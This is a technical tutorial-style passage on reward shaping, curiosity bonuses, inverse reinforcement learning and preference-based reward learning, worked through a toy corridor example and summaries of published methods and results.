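The main drawback is that the designer must choose how quickly to fade the bonus. In the small grid, removing it after 5 episodes worked best when the advice was bad, and after 50 when it was good. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good cannot choose this way. The guarantee holds for either setting, but fading the bonus too slowly prolongs the harm if the advice is bad, and some of the benefit of good advice is lost if the bonus fades too quickly.

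### Taking back curiosity bonuses

Some bonuses reward exploration instead of progress. Random network distillation (RND), for example, trains one neural network to predict the outputs of another, fixed network with random weights. The agent's bonus is the prediction error, which tends to be high in unfamiliar states. Such bonuses can also distract the agent from its task. In one demonstration, an agent rewarded for seeing unpredictable things got stuck in front of a screen showing random images.

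Because curiosity bonuses change as the agent gains experience, they are not a fixed function of states and actions. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, avoid the need to write down a potential. Their method pays the bonuses F₀, F₁ and so on as usual until the last move of the episode. On that move the agent pays them all back, with an increase that cancels the effect of discounting. If the episode has N moves, the charge is

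F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ.

An agent that walks from A to G in the corridor collects two bonuses of 0.5, then loses 0.5/0.81 + 0.5/0.9 ≈ 1.17 on entering G. The potentials at the start of this section required the same deduction. An agent that moves between B and C until the episode ends also loses everything it collected, leaving its true return of 0.

The bonuses an agent has already collected will be subtracted from its reward whatever it does next. Any later bonuses will also be subtracted in full, so they cannot make one action better than another. The optimal policies therefore stay the same, provided that episodes end and the bonus for a move does not depend on later actions. RND meets the second condition, but some bonuses for keeping future options open do not.

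The large final penalty can make states near the end of an episode look bad, even if the goal is among them. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a normalised version, which subtracts the average bonus from each bonus the agent receives, so that the final penalty averages zero. They used DoorKey, with a bonus that shrank each time the agent returned to the same position. With a large bonus, the normalised version converged after 1.26 million steps and the unmodified bonus after 6.07 million. Their final policies took an average of 51 and 62 steps, respectively, to finish an episode. Agents with no bonus, or with the modified bonus but no normalisation, did not learn the task. With a small bonus, the unmodified version learned slightly faster than the normalised one, and agents with no bonus ended with the shortest episodes.

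According to Forbes and colleagues, the method works because it subtracts the bonuses so late. An agent that already knew the correct action values would ignore the bonuses, so they can guide an agent only until it learns that they will be subtracted, which may happen too soon in an easy task.

Long episodes cause a more serious problem. With γ = 0.99, an agent that receives a bonus of 1 on the first move of a 1,000-move episode must have about 23,000 deducted on the last. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that agents trained this way never scored a point in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with long episodes and very rare rewards. A variant called generalized reward matching cancels each bonus after a fixed delay, which limits the size of the deduction. In the same game it worked best with a delay of one step, which leaves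 little time for the bonus to guide the agent, and it still did worse than unmodified RND.

### Correcting only the harmful bonuses

Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), the method from the 2025 paper, is less strict than potential-based methods, which prevent bonuses from favouring any action over another. Preserving the optimal policies only requires that actions optimal under the true reward remain equally good with the bonuses, and that all other actions remain worse. ADOPS changes a bonus only if the bonus would break one of these conditions.

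In the corridor with its bonus of 0.5, the policy of always moving right is worth 2.17 at A, 1.85 at B and 1.5 at C, counting both true rewards and bonuses. If the agent turned back once at C and then resumed the policy, it would earn 0.9 × 1.85 = 1.665, which is more than 1.5. The ideal form of ADOPS therefore subtracts slightly more than 0.165 from the reward for moving left at C. A similar calculation gives a penalty of slightly more than 0.10 for moving left at B. All other rewards stay the same, so the agent still receives the full 0.5 bonus for every step to the right.

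To calculate these adjustments, the algorithm needs the optimal values, which the agent is still trying to learn. The practical version instead estimates values for the agent's current policy, separately for the true reward and the bonuses. It compares each action with the policy's average performance and raises or lowers the bonus so that actions worse than average under the true reward also look worse with the bonus. Unlike the 2024 method, it does not require episodes to end, and the bonus may depend on later actions.

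The guarantee also depends on accurate value estimates and a learning algorithm that does not settle on a policy if changing one action in one state would produce a strictly preferred one. It therefore describes where training ends if it converges. An agent that has never found a reward has no useful estimates for identifying a harmful bonus, so Forbes and colleagues also tested a version that gives the unmodified bonus at first and gradually introduces the corrections.

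The comparison used Montezuma's Revenge with RND as the bonus, and 20 runs for most methods. PIES agents did well at first, but their scores fell rapidly as the weight on the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and never recovered, because the true reward was too rare to sustain what they had learned. All versions of ADOPS ended with higher average scores than PIES and unmodified RND, but only the version with gradual corrections was significantly better than RND (p = 0.038).

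## What a reward learned from demonstrations converges to

To infer a reward from recorded behaviour, an inverse reinforcement learner has to assume some link between the two. Skalse and Abate (2024) call this link a behavioural model in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*.

Three models are common. An optimal demonstrator always takes a best action. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes mistakes, but costly mistakes are rarer, because it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × optimal advantage). The larger β is, the fewer mistakes it makes. A maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator maximises its return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, which has weight 1/β. With β = 10, the three demonstrators move right in the unshaped corridor with these probabilities:

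| State | Optimal | Boltzmann-rational | Maximum-causal-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 69% | 60% |
| B | 100% | 85% | 74% |
| C | 100% | 87% | 81% |

The last demonstrator moves right least often because its bonus for unpredictability stops when it reaches G, which gives it a reason to linger.

### Rewards that produce the same data

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* treats a data source as a function f that takes a reward and returns data, such as the demonstrator's policy. The learner observes f(R\*), where R\* is the true reward. Even with unlimited data and a correct behavioural model, the learner can converge to any reward R' for which f(R') = f(R\*). Another function, g, represents how the reward is used. The earlier condition for harmless ambiguity then becomes that any two rewards with the same value of f also have the same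 value of g.

If the demonstrator is optimal and takes every optimal action at least sometimes, R' can be any reward with the same optimal actions as the true reward. In the corridor, R' could be either a goal reward of 5 or the true reward plus the earlier bonus of 0.1 for moving from A to B.

Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy demonstrators reveal more, because how often they choose a worse action depends on how much worse it is. A goal reward of 5 would raise the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's probability of moving right at A from 69% to 98%. The bonus of 0.1 would lower the probability at B from 85% to 69%. For both models, the policy determines the reward up to potential-based shaping and redistribution of reward among successor states.

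Economists, who estimate people's preferences from sequences of choices, knew about the shaping ambiguity before machine learning researchers studied it. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that two rewards giving the same choice probabilities differ only by a potential-based shaping term. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general state and action spaces, for tasks of fixed length.

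In practice a learner has trajectories rather than the policy itself, so it learns nothing about moves that can never occur. It also learns little about states that an optimal demonstrator avoids. If the demonstrator starts at B and always walks to G, the rewards at A could be almost anything, as long as they are not high enough to make turning left at B worthwhile.

### Redistribution among successor states

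An action can have several possible outcomes, and a reward function can assign a different reward to each. Redistribution changes these rewards but keeps their average the same for each action in each state. Redistribution cannot change the rewards in the corridor, because each action there has only one outcome.

Suppose instead that the floor at B is slippery, so that moving right succeeds with probability 0.8 and leaves the agent at B otherwise. The true reward is 0 either way. If the reward is changed to 1 for reaching C and −4 for slipping, the expected reward for moving right is still 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. All action values therefore stay the same, and so does the demonstrator's behaviour.

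If the reward function can depend only on the state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute, which is why the economists' result involves only potentials.

### Demonstrators trained with shaping

Suppose an engineer trains three demonstrators in the corridor, one on the true reward, one with the informative potential added and one with the random potential added. If each fits the behavioural model exactly, their recordings are statistically identical, because shaping leaves the optimal advantages unchanged and so doesn't affect how optimal or Boltzmann-rational demonstrators behave.

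The proof for maximum causal entropy repeats the Bellman argument with one change. In place of the highest action value, this demonstrator's Bellman equation has a soft maximum,

(1/β) log Σₐ exp(βQ(s, a)).

Subtracting Φ(s) from every action value in a state also subtracts Φ(s) from the soft maximum, so the rest of the proof still holds. The differences between action values stay the same, and the action probabilities depend only on those differences. The learner therefore cannot tell whether anyone used shaping or which potential they used.

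A shaping potential can affect the learned reward if the demonstrator has not finished training. The greedy agent with the random potential, for example, kept bumping into the wall after its first success. A learner that treated recordings of that agent as optimal behaviour would infer that staying at A is best. Removing the shaping later would not correct this mistake about the task.

A bonus that changes the task affects even perfect demonstrations. With the bonus of 0.5 for every step to the right, the optimal agent moves between B and C forever. A learner that fits this behaviour returns a reward under which turning back at C is best, so an agent trained on that reward never reaches G either. The demonstrations contain no evidence that the designer wanted the agent to reach G.

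### Which equivalent reward the learner returns

All three rewards in the table below explain the maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator's behaviour equally well.

| Move | True reward | Log-probability reward | Reward if moving right must earn 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |
| A to A (into the wall) | 0 | −0.09 | −0.081 |
| B to C | 0 | −0.03 | 0 |
| B to A | 0 | −0.13 | −0.171 |
| C to G | 1 | −0.02 | 0 |
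| C to B | 0 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

The third column is the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability for each move, divided by β. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that this log-probability reward is always a valid answer. It equals the true reward shaped with the demonstrator's value function. A learner can therefore obtain a valid reward by copying the policy and taking logarithms, without working out what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

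The last column comes from a normalisation, an extra assumption that picks out one reward. A common one selects an action and sets its reward to zero in every state. In the corridor, this gives the true reward if the action is moving left, but if it is moving right, it gives the true reward shaped with the ideal potential, and reaching the goal appears to earn nothing.

Other design choices can unintentionally have the same effect. Many learners penalise the sum of squared rewards to keep the values small. That sum is 1 for the true reward and about 0.06 for the log-probability reward, so such a learner would not return the true reward. A learner that minimised the number of non-zero rewards would return it.

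The learned reward can also depend on the learner's initial values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the fitting objective is flat in the directions that correspond to shaping. If a learner stores the reward as one number per move and fits those numbers by plain gradient descent, training never changes them along the flat directions, so any shaping in the initial values remains. If the initial values are random, the learned reward includes shaping from a random potential, even if the demonstrator never received any shaping.

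Some recent methods choose explicitly among the rewards compatible with the demonstrations. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) returns a central point of the set of these rewards, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows the set with assumptions about sparsity and rank.

Two equivalent rewards can differ greatly as training signals. In *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping*, Cooke, Klyne and colleagues (2023) used a 5-by-5 grid to compare an original reward, a shaped version of it, and a reward that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning had inferred from the optimal policy. They trained DQN on each reward for 50,000 steps, with 500 runs. DQN learned fastest with the shaped reward, but with the inferred reward it got stuck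 in one state and never reached the goal. The shaped reward isn't yet practical, because its potential used the optimal values, which an engineer would know only after solving the task.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, tries to learn the reward and the potential as separate functions. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a classifier to tell the expert's moves from those of a policy that is learning to imitate the expert. The classifier estimates the probability that a move came from the expert as

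exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

where f is a learned function and π(a|s) is the policy's probability of the move. The policy then trains on the reward f − log π(a|s), which is higher for moves that look more like the expert's, and the two steps repeat.

Once the policy matches the expert, the classifier can do no better than one half for every move. That happens when f equals the logarithm of the expert's probability, so without further restrictions AIRL returns the log-probability reward. Fu and colleagues therefore require f to have the form

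f(s, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The function g depends only on the state, so it cannot represent which action the expert preferred. The potential h has to represent that instead. After training, the engineer keeps g and discards h.

Fu and colleagues prove that, under several assumptions, g equals the true reward plus a constant and h equals the expert's value function plus a constant. The true reward must depend only on the current state, and the environment must be deterministic. A chain of links must also join every pair of states, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one move. The corridor meets this condition because A can lead to A or B, B to A or C, and C to B or G.

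In a test with 16 states and random transition probabilities, the state-only version recovered the true reward, while a version in which g could also depend on the action recovered a shaped advantage. After the transition probabilities changed, the state-only reward still led to optimal behaviour, but the action-dependent reward led to behaviour little better than random.

Two further tests changed the task between learning the reward and using it. The first moved the opening in a maze wall from one side to the other. Only the agent trained on the state-only reward reliably reached the goal, because the other rewards favoured the old route. The second test shrank and disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to run. With the state-only reward, the robot learned to crawl forwards and scored 130, compared with 316 when trained on the true reward and −59 when reusing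 a policy that had imitated the expert on the intact robot.

The restriction to states is also the method's main weakness. Fu and colleagues prove that a reward must be state-only to give the right behaviour under all dynamics, but many real objectives depend on actions, for example because movement uses energy. On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the unrestricted version scored 1,839 in the original environment and the state-only version scored 892. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lets the reward depend on actions again and ties the potential to empowerment, a measure of how much control the agent has over what happens next. The method assumes that this is the right potential, which cannot be checked from the demonstrations.

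The unknown constant can also cause trouble because, according to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), adding a constant to every reward is safe only if something controls the length of episodes. The corridor rewards moves rather than states, but a state-only g can still explain the behaviour if it gives A, B and C the same reward c and h makes up the difference. If the engineer fixes h at zero in G, c must be −1/9, a small penalty per step that makes an agent trained on g hurry to the goal. If h is free at G, c can be any number. A c of zero gives the agent no guidance, and a positive c trains it never to finish.

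### Using a learned reward in a new environment

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies under any transition probabilities, as long as the shaping term for each move is γΦ(s') − Φ(s), where s' is the state the agent actually reaches. A reward learned as a function of only the state and action has the old destination built into it, so it can fail in a new environment where the same action leads to a different state.

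Suppose the learner has returned the last column of the earlier table as a reward for pressing "right" or "left" in each state, and someone then reverses the controls at A and B but not at C. The agent now has to press "left" twice to get from A to C, for a discounted reward of −0.081 − 0.9 × 0.171 ≈ −0.23. Pressing "right" keeps it at the wall with a reward of 0, so it stays there. The unshaped reward, 1 for pressing "right" at C, would still lead it to G.

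Letting the reward depend on the next state avoids this problem but brings redistribution back. On the slippery floor, the rewards of 1 for reaching C and −4 for slipping averaged zero. If the move succeeds only half the time in the new environment, they average −1.5, and if it succeeds nine times in ten, they average 0.5. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that wherever an action's outcome probabilities have changed, redistribution can give that action any average reward in the new environment.

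Demonstrations from more than one environment can reduce the ambiguity. An expert who works in the corridor with reversed controls will mostly press "left" at A, which the reward in the last column cannot explain. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives the general condition for rewards that depend on the state and action. Each environment has its own set of shaping terms that leave behaviour there unchanged. If the sets for two environments share only constants, then two experts with the same reward, one in each environment, determine that reward up to a constant. In the paper's setting, where tasks never end, the reward then transfers exactly to any other dynamics.

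This result assumes that the learner knows both experts' policies perfectly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use a two-state example to show that it can fail badly otherwise. The true reward is 1 in one state and 0 in the other. Actions have no effect in the first environment and almost none in the second, so the experts' behaviour reveals almost nothing about the reward. The learner could return the true reward with its sign reversed, and both experts would still look nearly optimal under it. Although the condition on shaping terms holds, the reversed reward leads to very poor behaviour in a third environment where actions do matter.

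They therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how much the two sets of shaping terms differ, based on the angles between them. If the angles are large enough, a reward learned from finite data can be transferred to any dynamics, and the resulting loss is bounded. With one expert, they can guarantee transfer only when the dynamics change slightly.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026), the learner chooses where the expert demonstrates. It first tries every available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the environment that would most reduce its remaining uncertainty. After n rounds, the loss from using the learned reward in any of these environments is roughly proportional to 1/n, however many environments there are. In the paper's experiments, the method needed up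 to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods. The guarantee on the loss assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how random the expert's choices are. The method also cannot recover a part of the reward that none of the available environments reveals.

### Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

The results so far assume that the behavioural model is correct. Skalse and Abate study what happens when it is slightly wrong. An error in β is harmless because it only rescales the learned reward. If a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator has β = 10 and the learner assumes 5, the learner infers a goal reward of 2 instead of 1.

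Errors in the discount factor are worse. Skalse and Abate give an example in which an agent can go to its destination directly or through an intermediate state. The example adds 0.9x to the reward for entering the intermediate state and subtracts x from the reward for leaving it. With γ = 0.9 this is ordinary shaping, so a learner that assumes 0.9 cannot rule out the changed reward. If the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.91, the change makes the indirect route worth 0.01x less. With x = 100 the difference is 1, which may be enough to reverse the agent's choice of route. The discount mismatch described earlier therefore also affects what the learner infers.

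A wrong model of the dynamics has a similar effect through redistribution. In another of their examples, an agent on a slippery grid that tries to move right goes straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for every move with a rightward component. A second could give −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, and if the signs are reversed for leftward moves, they produce the same behaviour on this grid. A learner that wrongly believes the moves are reliable would conclude that the first function favours moving right and the second favours moving left.

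Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, removes the guarantee that the learned reward ranks policies roughly as the true reward does. This holds for all three behavioural models and nearly all environments. They also prove that small errors in the observed policy can remove the guarantee for the two noisy models. For example, a reward may consist of a large shaping term plus a tiny task reward. Reversing the sign of the task reward hardly changes the noisy behaviour, but it reverses the ranking of policies.

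These worst cases depend on the learner returning an extreme reward. The smaller the error in the discount factor, the larger x must be to do damage, and a learner that penalises large rewards is unlikely to choose such an extreme reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues from 2021 in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors and better models reduced them. So a more accurate behavioural model can help in practice, even without a guarantee.

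Human demonstrators are likely to violate several assumptions at once. Many studies suggest that people do not discount at a constant rate, and they may act on information that the learner lacks. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that the learned reward can reflect people's beliefs and constraints if the model leaves out part of the situation. For example, a driver who avoids a bridge because she thinks it is closed would appear to dislike bridges.

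## What a reward learned from comparisons converges to

Recordings of a trained demonstrator hide potential-based shaping, but a judge's comparisons of fragments can reveal it.

### The comparison model and its loss

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the method that most later work follows. If the two fragments have partial returns Σ₁ and Σ₂, the judge prefers the first with probability

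P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Σ₁ − Σ₂))).

This probability is the logistic function of β times the difference in partial returns. With β = 1, differences of 0, 1 and 3 give probabilities of 0.5, 0.73 and 0.95. A larger β means a less noisy judge. Multiplying every reward by 2 has the same effect as doubling β, so most implementations set β to 1, as the examples below do.

The reward model learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum over all comparisons of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when, for every pair, the predicted probability that the judge picks the first fragment equals the frequency with which the judge picks it. If that frequency is 73%, the learned partial returns must differ by 1. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient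 in Two Acts* (2026) use the same loss.

Researchers often replace the human judge with a program that computes both partial returns from a known reward. These labels cost almost nothing, and the researchers can check the final policy against the known reward. Christiano and colleagues did this for eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. A benchmark's reward may be dense, and in these robot tasks it depended on distances, positions and velocities. If the known reward includes potential-based shaping, the program computes the returns from the shaped reward, and the reward model may learn the shaping too.

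### Fragments reveal shaping, whole trajectories mostly hide it

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* answers this for a judge who follows the logistic model exactly, discounts rewards within each fragment and compares every possible pair many times. If the fragments can start anywhere and have any length, the comparisons fix the reward of every possible transition. The proof compares a one-step fragment with an empty one, whose partial return is 0. If the judge prefers the single step with probability p, its reward must be

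R = (1/β) log(p / (1 − p)).

With the informative potential, the judge prefers the move from A to B to the empty fragment with probability 0.77, and applying the formula to that probability recovers the shaped reward of 1.2. The reward model therefore converges to the shaped reward for any potential.

Comparisons of whole trajectories, from a starting state onwards, constrain the reward less. They determine it only up to shaping with a potential that has the same value at every starting state. Such shaping leaves the comparisons unchanged because its terms telescope, subtracting the same Φ(s₀) from every return. In both cases, the reward for moves that never occur can be anything.

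Conversely, suppose two rewards lead to the same comparisons. Their returns must then differ by the same constant k on every whole trajectory. For any state s that the agent can reach, fix one route to it of n moves. If the two returns differ by d along this route, the returns from s onward must differ by (k − d)/γⁿ, whatever the agent does after s. This amount can therefore serve as the potential of s, and the difference between the two rewards is exactly the shaping reward for that potential.

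The table shows the probability that a judge in the corridor prefers the first option in each pair. The last two rows compare whole trajectories, with discounting.

| Comparison | True reward | With informative potential | With random potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B, or B to C | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.001 |
| A to B, or B to A | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.003 |
| Direct route from A, or the same route after one step at the wall | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
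| Direct route from A, or direct route from C | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

In the first row, the shaped rewards differ by 1.2 − 1.1 = 0.1 with the informative potential and by −2.9 − 3.7 = −6.6 with the random one. In the third row, the true returns are 0.81 and 0.729. Shaping adds 3 to both or subtracts 2 from both, so the difference is always 0.081. The last row shows why the potential must be equal at all starting states. The informative potential is 2 lower at A than at C, which shifts the comparison by 2. If the judge only compares trajectories with the same starting state, the comparisons don't reveal this difference either.

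The learned reward may contain a potential even when potentials do not affect the comparisons. In that case, the reward model's initial values and any penalty on large rewards determine which one, as with demonstrations.

Comparisons, unlike demonstrations, also change when reward is redistributed among successor states. On the slippery floor, the probability that a judge shown the two outcomes as separate fragments prefers reaching C to slipping would be 0.5 if both earn 0, and 0.993 if reaching C earns 1 and slipping earns −4.

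### Fragments of equal length

In practice, judges compare non-empty clips. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, and most later work also uses fragments of equal length. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* leaves open what happens when the length is restricted. Part of the answer is that a constant added to every reward cannot be determined from the comparisons, because it adds the same amount to the totals of all fragments of equal length.

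As with rewards learned from demonstrations, this constant can change the optimal policy if the agent controls how long an episode lasts. In the corridor, bumping into the wall forever earns an extra 10c, while the three-step walk to G earns an extra 2.71c, so the agent never finishes if c exceeds about 0.11. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) found in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that the usual method performed "catastrophically poorly" in grid worlds with terminal states unless they corrected for this.

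One remedy is to continue each clip after the agent reaches the goal, with extra steps in G whose reward is fixed at zero. A clip that reaches G in three moves and stays there for one step then has 3c in its total reward, while a clip with four ordinary moves has 4c, so the constant affects the comparison. Christiano and colleagues instead removed all variable-length episodes, mainly because the end of an episode gives the agent information about the task that should come only from the judge.

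They also subtracted the average from the learned rewards, since the comparisons did not determine it. This is safe if episodes have a fixed length, but in the corridor its effect depends on the potential. If all six moves count equally, the average reward is 0.17 without shaping and 0.52 with the informative potential, and subtracting either amount gives the agent a reason to finish sooner. With the random potential the average is −0.42. Subtracting it adds 0.42 to the reward for every move, well above the limit of 0.11, so the agent stays in the corridor forever.

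### Sums without discounting

Christiano and colleagues sum the rewards in a fragment without discounting, which assumes the judge is indifferent to when things happen within the fragment. They note that discounting would also be reasonable. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* also uses undiscounted sums.

If the shaping was built for γ = 0.9, these sums no longer telescope. With the informative potential, the direct route from A has an undiscounted sum of 1.2 + 1.1 + 2 = 4.3. Waiting one step at the wall first adds 0.3, for a total of 4.6. The judge prefers the direct route with probability 0.43 instead of 0.52, and so chooses the delayed route more often than not. A judge who used the true reward would have no preference, because both routes earn 1. With the random potential, the sums are −1.2 for the direct route and −1.4 for the delayed one, and the judge prefers the direct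 route with probability 0.55.

This is the discount mismatch described earlier, with a judge whose discount factor is 1. For each state the agent enters, the judge adds −0.1Φ(s') to what correct undiscounted shaping would give. The potential at A is −3 in one case and 2 in the other, so each step at the wall adds 0.3 in the first case and subtracts 0.2 in the second.

A label that favours delay does not necessarily produce an agent that delays. If the reward model also adds up rewards without discounting, and the comparisons include fragments of every kind, the model still recovers the shaped reward of each move, including 0.3 for the wall and 1.2 for moving from A to B. An agent that trains on these rewards with γ = 0.9 walks straight to G, because the shaping is correct for that discount factor.

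However, the comparisons contain no information about which discount factor the shaping was built for. Knox and colleagues prove a related result for one-step fragments, where discounting doesn't affect the partial return, and conclude that the discount factor would have to accompany the data. In the corridor, the learned reward is safe with a discount factor of 0.9, but at 0.99 the agent would stay at the wall, as in the earlier mismatch example.

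Comparing complete episodes is riskier here than comparing short fragments. Suppose the judge compares only episodes that start at A and end at G, using undiscounted sums and the informative potential. Relative to the direct route, each bump into the wall adds 0.3 to the sum, each detour from B to A and back adds 0.5, and each detour from C to B and back adds 0.3. A reward model can reproduce all these comparisons by giving 0.3 for bumping into the wall, 0.5 for moving from B to A, 0.3 for moving from C to B, and nothing for any move to the right, including the move into G. An agent trained on this reward with γ = 0.9 keeps bumping into the wall. If both the judge and the reward model discounted at 0.9, the comparisons would rule this reward out.

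### Reward models that ignore the next state

The reward model of Christiano and colleagues usually takes the current observation and action as input, but not the next state. This makes no difference in a deterministic environment, where the action determines the next state. In a random environment, the model cannot represent most shaping exactly.

On the slippery floor, where moving right from B succeeds with probability 0.8, the random potential gives a reward of 3.7 for reaching C and 0.1 for slipping, for an expected reward of 2.98. If the model must give the action a single reward, 2.98 is the right one because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

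But the model fits the judge's choices, not the average reward. Suppose the judge compares each outcome with resting at G, which earns 0. The judge prefers reaching C over resting with probability 0.976, and prefers slipping over resting with probability 0.525. Weighted by how often each outcome occurs, these probabilities average 0.886. The reward that predicts this frequency is 2.05, which is 0.93 below the average reward. If the other rewards are correct, this error makes moving right from B so unattractive that an agent never goes to the goal.

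With the informative potential, the two outcomes earn 1.1 and 0.2. The fitted reward is then 0.90 instead of 0.92, and the agent still goes to the goal. The error is small because the logistic function is nearly straight over such a short range. The exact numbers depend on what the judge compares the move with, but large differences in potential generally make the problem worse.

### Judges who never make mistakes

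Many synthetic judges always pick the fragment with the higher partial return, so they give the same label for a difference of 0.1 as for one of 6.6. These noise-free labels contain less information than a noisy judge's, because how often a noisy judge picks each fragment shows how large the difference is.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes how a perfect judge ranks fragments. In some tasks, the ranking also stays the same under any change that preserves the order of the single-step rewards and keeps zero rewards at zero. Apart from changes to the rewards of impossible moves, no other change preserves the ranking in any task. So the judge's comparisons still reveal shaping that changes the order of the single-step rewards. In the corridor, a judge with the informative potential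 always prefers moving from A to B over moving from B to C, and a judge with the random potential always prefers the reverse.

A ranking of outcomes may not be enough to find the best policy. Knox and colleagues give an example in which an agent can take a safe action with a reward of 0 or gamble on a fair coin, where losing gives a reward of -10. The agent should gamble if winning gives 11 but not if it gives 9, yet in both cases a perfect judge ranks winning first, the safe result second and losing last.

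Shaping can cause the same problem without any randomness. With the informative potential, the wall move in the corridor (0.3) ranks between moving from B to C (1.1) and moving from B to A (−0.7). A reward model could give the wall move 1.0 without changing this order. An agent that stayed at the wall would then earn 10, compared with 3.81 for walking to G. Labels from the true reward would have prevented this, because the wall move would have tied with every other move that doesn't enter the goal.

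Longer fragments can restore some of the missing information. With discounting, two bumps into the wall earn 0.57, and so does going from A to B and back. A perfect judge reports a tie, which rules out a wall reward of 1.0. Such ties depend on correct discounting. A judge who adds the rewards without discounting gets 0.6 for the wall and 0.5 for the round trip, and so prefers the wall.

Shaping with equal potential at all starting states does not change how a perfect judge ranks whole trajectories, and neither does positive scaling. Other changes may also preserve the ranking, and the paper does not identify them all. If the judge instead compares lotteries (probability distributions over trajectories) by their average return, only these two changes preserve the ranking, again ignoring moves that never occur. In the coin example, a judge who compared the whole gamble with the safe action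 would choose differently for a win of 11 and a win of 9.

With perfect labels, the logistic loss also has no minimum. If a reward model already ranks every pair correctly and there are no ties, doubling its rewards makes its predictions more confident and lowers the loss. In practice, a penalty on large weights or a limit on training time stops the rewards from growing, and therefore determines their scale. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) sets the scale explicitly by fitting a reward to noiseless rankings and then rescaling it so that the average preference probability is 0.9.

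### Learning from limited data

The results on invariance assume unlimited comparisons. With fewer, the reward model learns some parts of a shaped reward much sooner than others. If the observed frequency must differ from 50% by about two standard errors, it takes about ten comparisons to show that a judge with the informative potential prefers moving from A to B over moving from B to A. It takes about 2,400 to show that the same judge prefers the direct route over the route with one wait. The reward model can therefore learn that moving right is progress long before it learns from whole trajectories that waiting is worse than going directly.

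The size of a large difference is also hard to learn, although its direction is easy. Under the random potential, the judge chooses the move from A to B over the move from B to C about once in 740 comparisons. After 100 comparisons, the judge has probably never made that choice, so a difference of 10 fits the data as well as one of 6.6. Estimating this difference directly takes about 180 times as many comparisons as estimating one near zero to the same precision. Comparisons with moves of intermediate reward can reduce this number.

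The size of the shaping rewards matters because they must cancel. In the corridor, overestimating the reward for the wall by just over 0.081 makes staying there the best policy, with or without shaping. The reward model therefore needs the same accuracy on rewards that lie between 0 and 1 without shaping, between −0.8 and 2 with the informative potential, and between −3.9 and 3.7 with the random potential.

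The estimated sizes are also accurate only if the judge's noise has the assumed form. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the better clip is. If a judge with the random potential did this but the reward model used the plain logistic formula, the learned difference between the moves from A to B and from B to C would be −2.9 instead of −6.6. The difference of 0.1 under the informative potential would shrink only to 0.09. Because large differences shrink by a greater proportion than small ones, the error distorts the reward instead of harmlessly rescaling it. Christiano and colleagues avoid this error by including the random answers in their model.

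Missing comparisons can also break the cancellation. Suppose the data never include the move from A to B, and the reward model gives that move a reward of 0 but gets all the others right. With labels from the true reward, 0 happens to be correct. With the informative potential, the value of walking from A to G falls from 3.81 to 2.61, below the 3 available at the wall, so the agent stays at the wall. With the random potential, the agent moves between A and B forever, because it no longer loses 2.9 when it returns to B but still gains 2.8 when it goes back to A.

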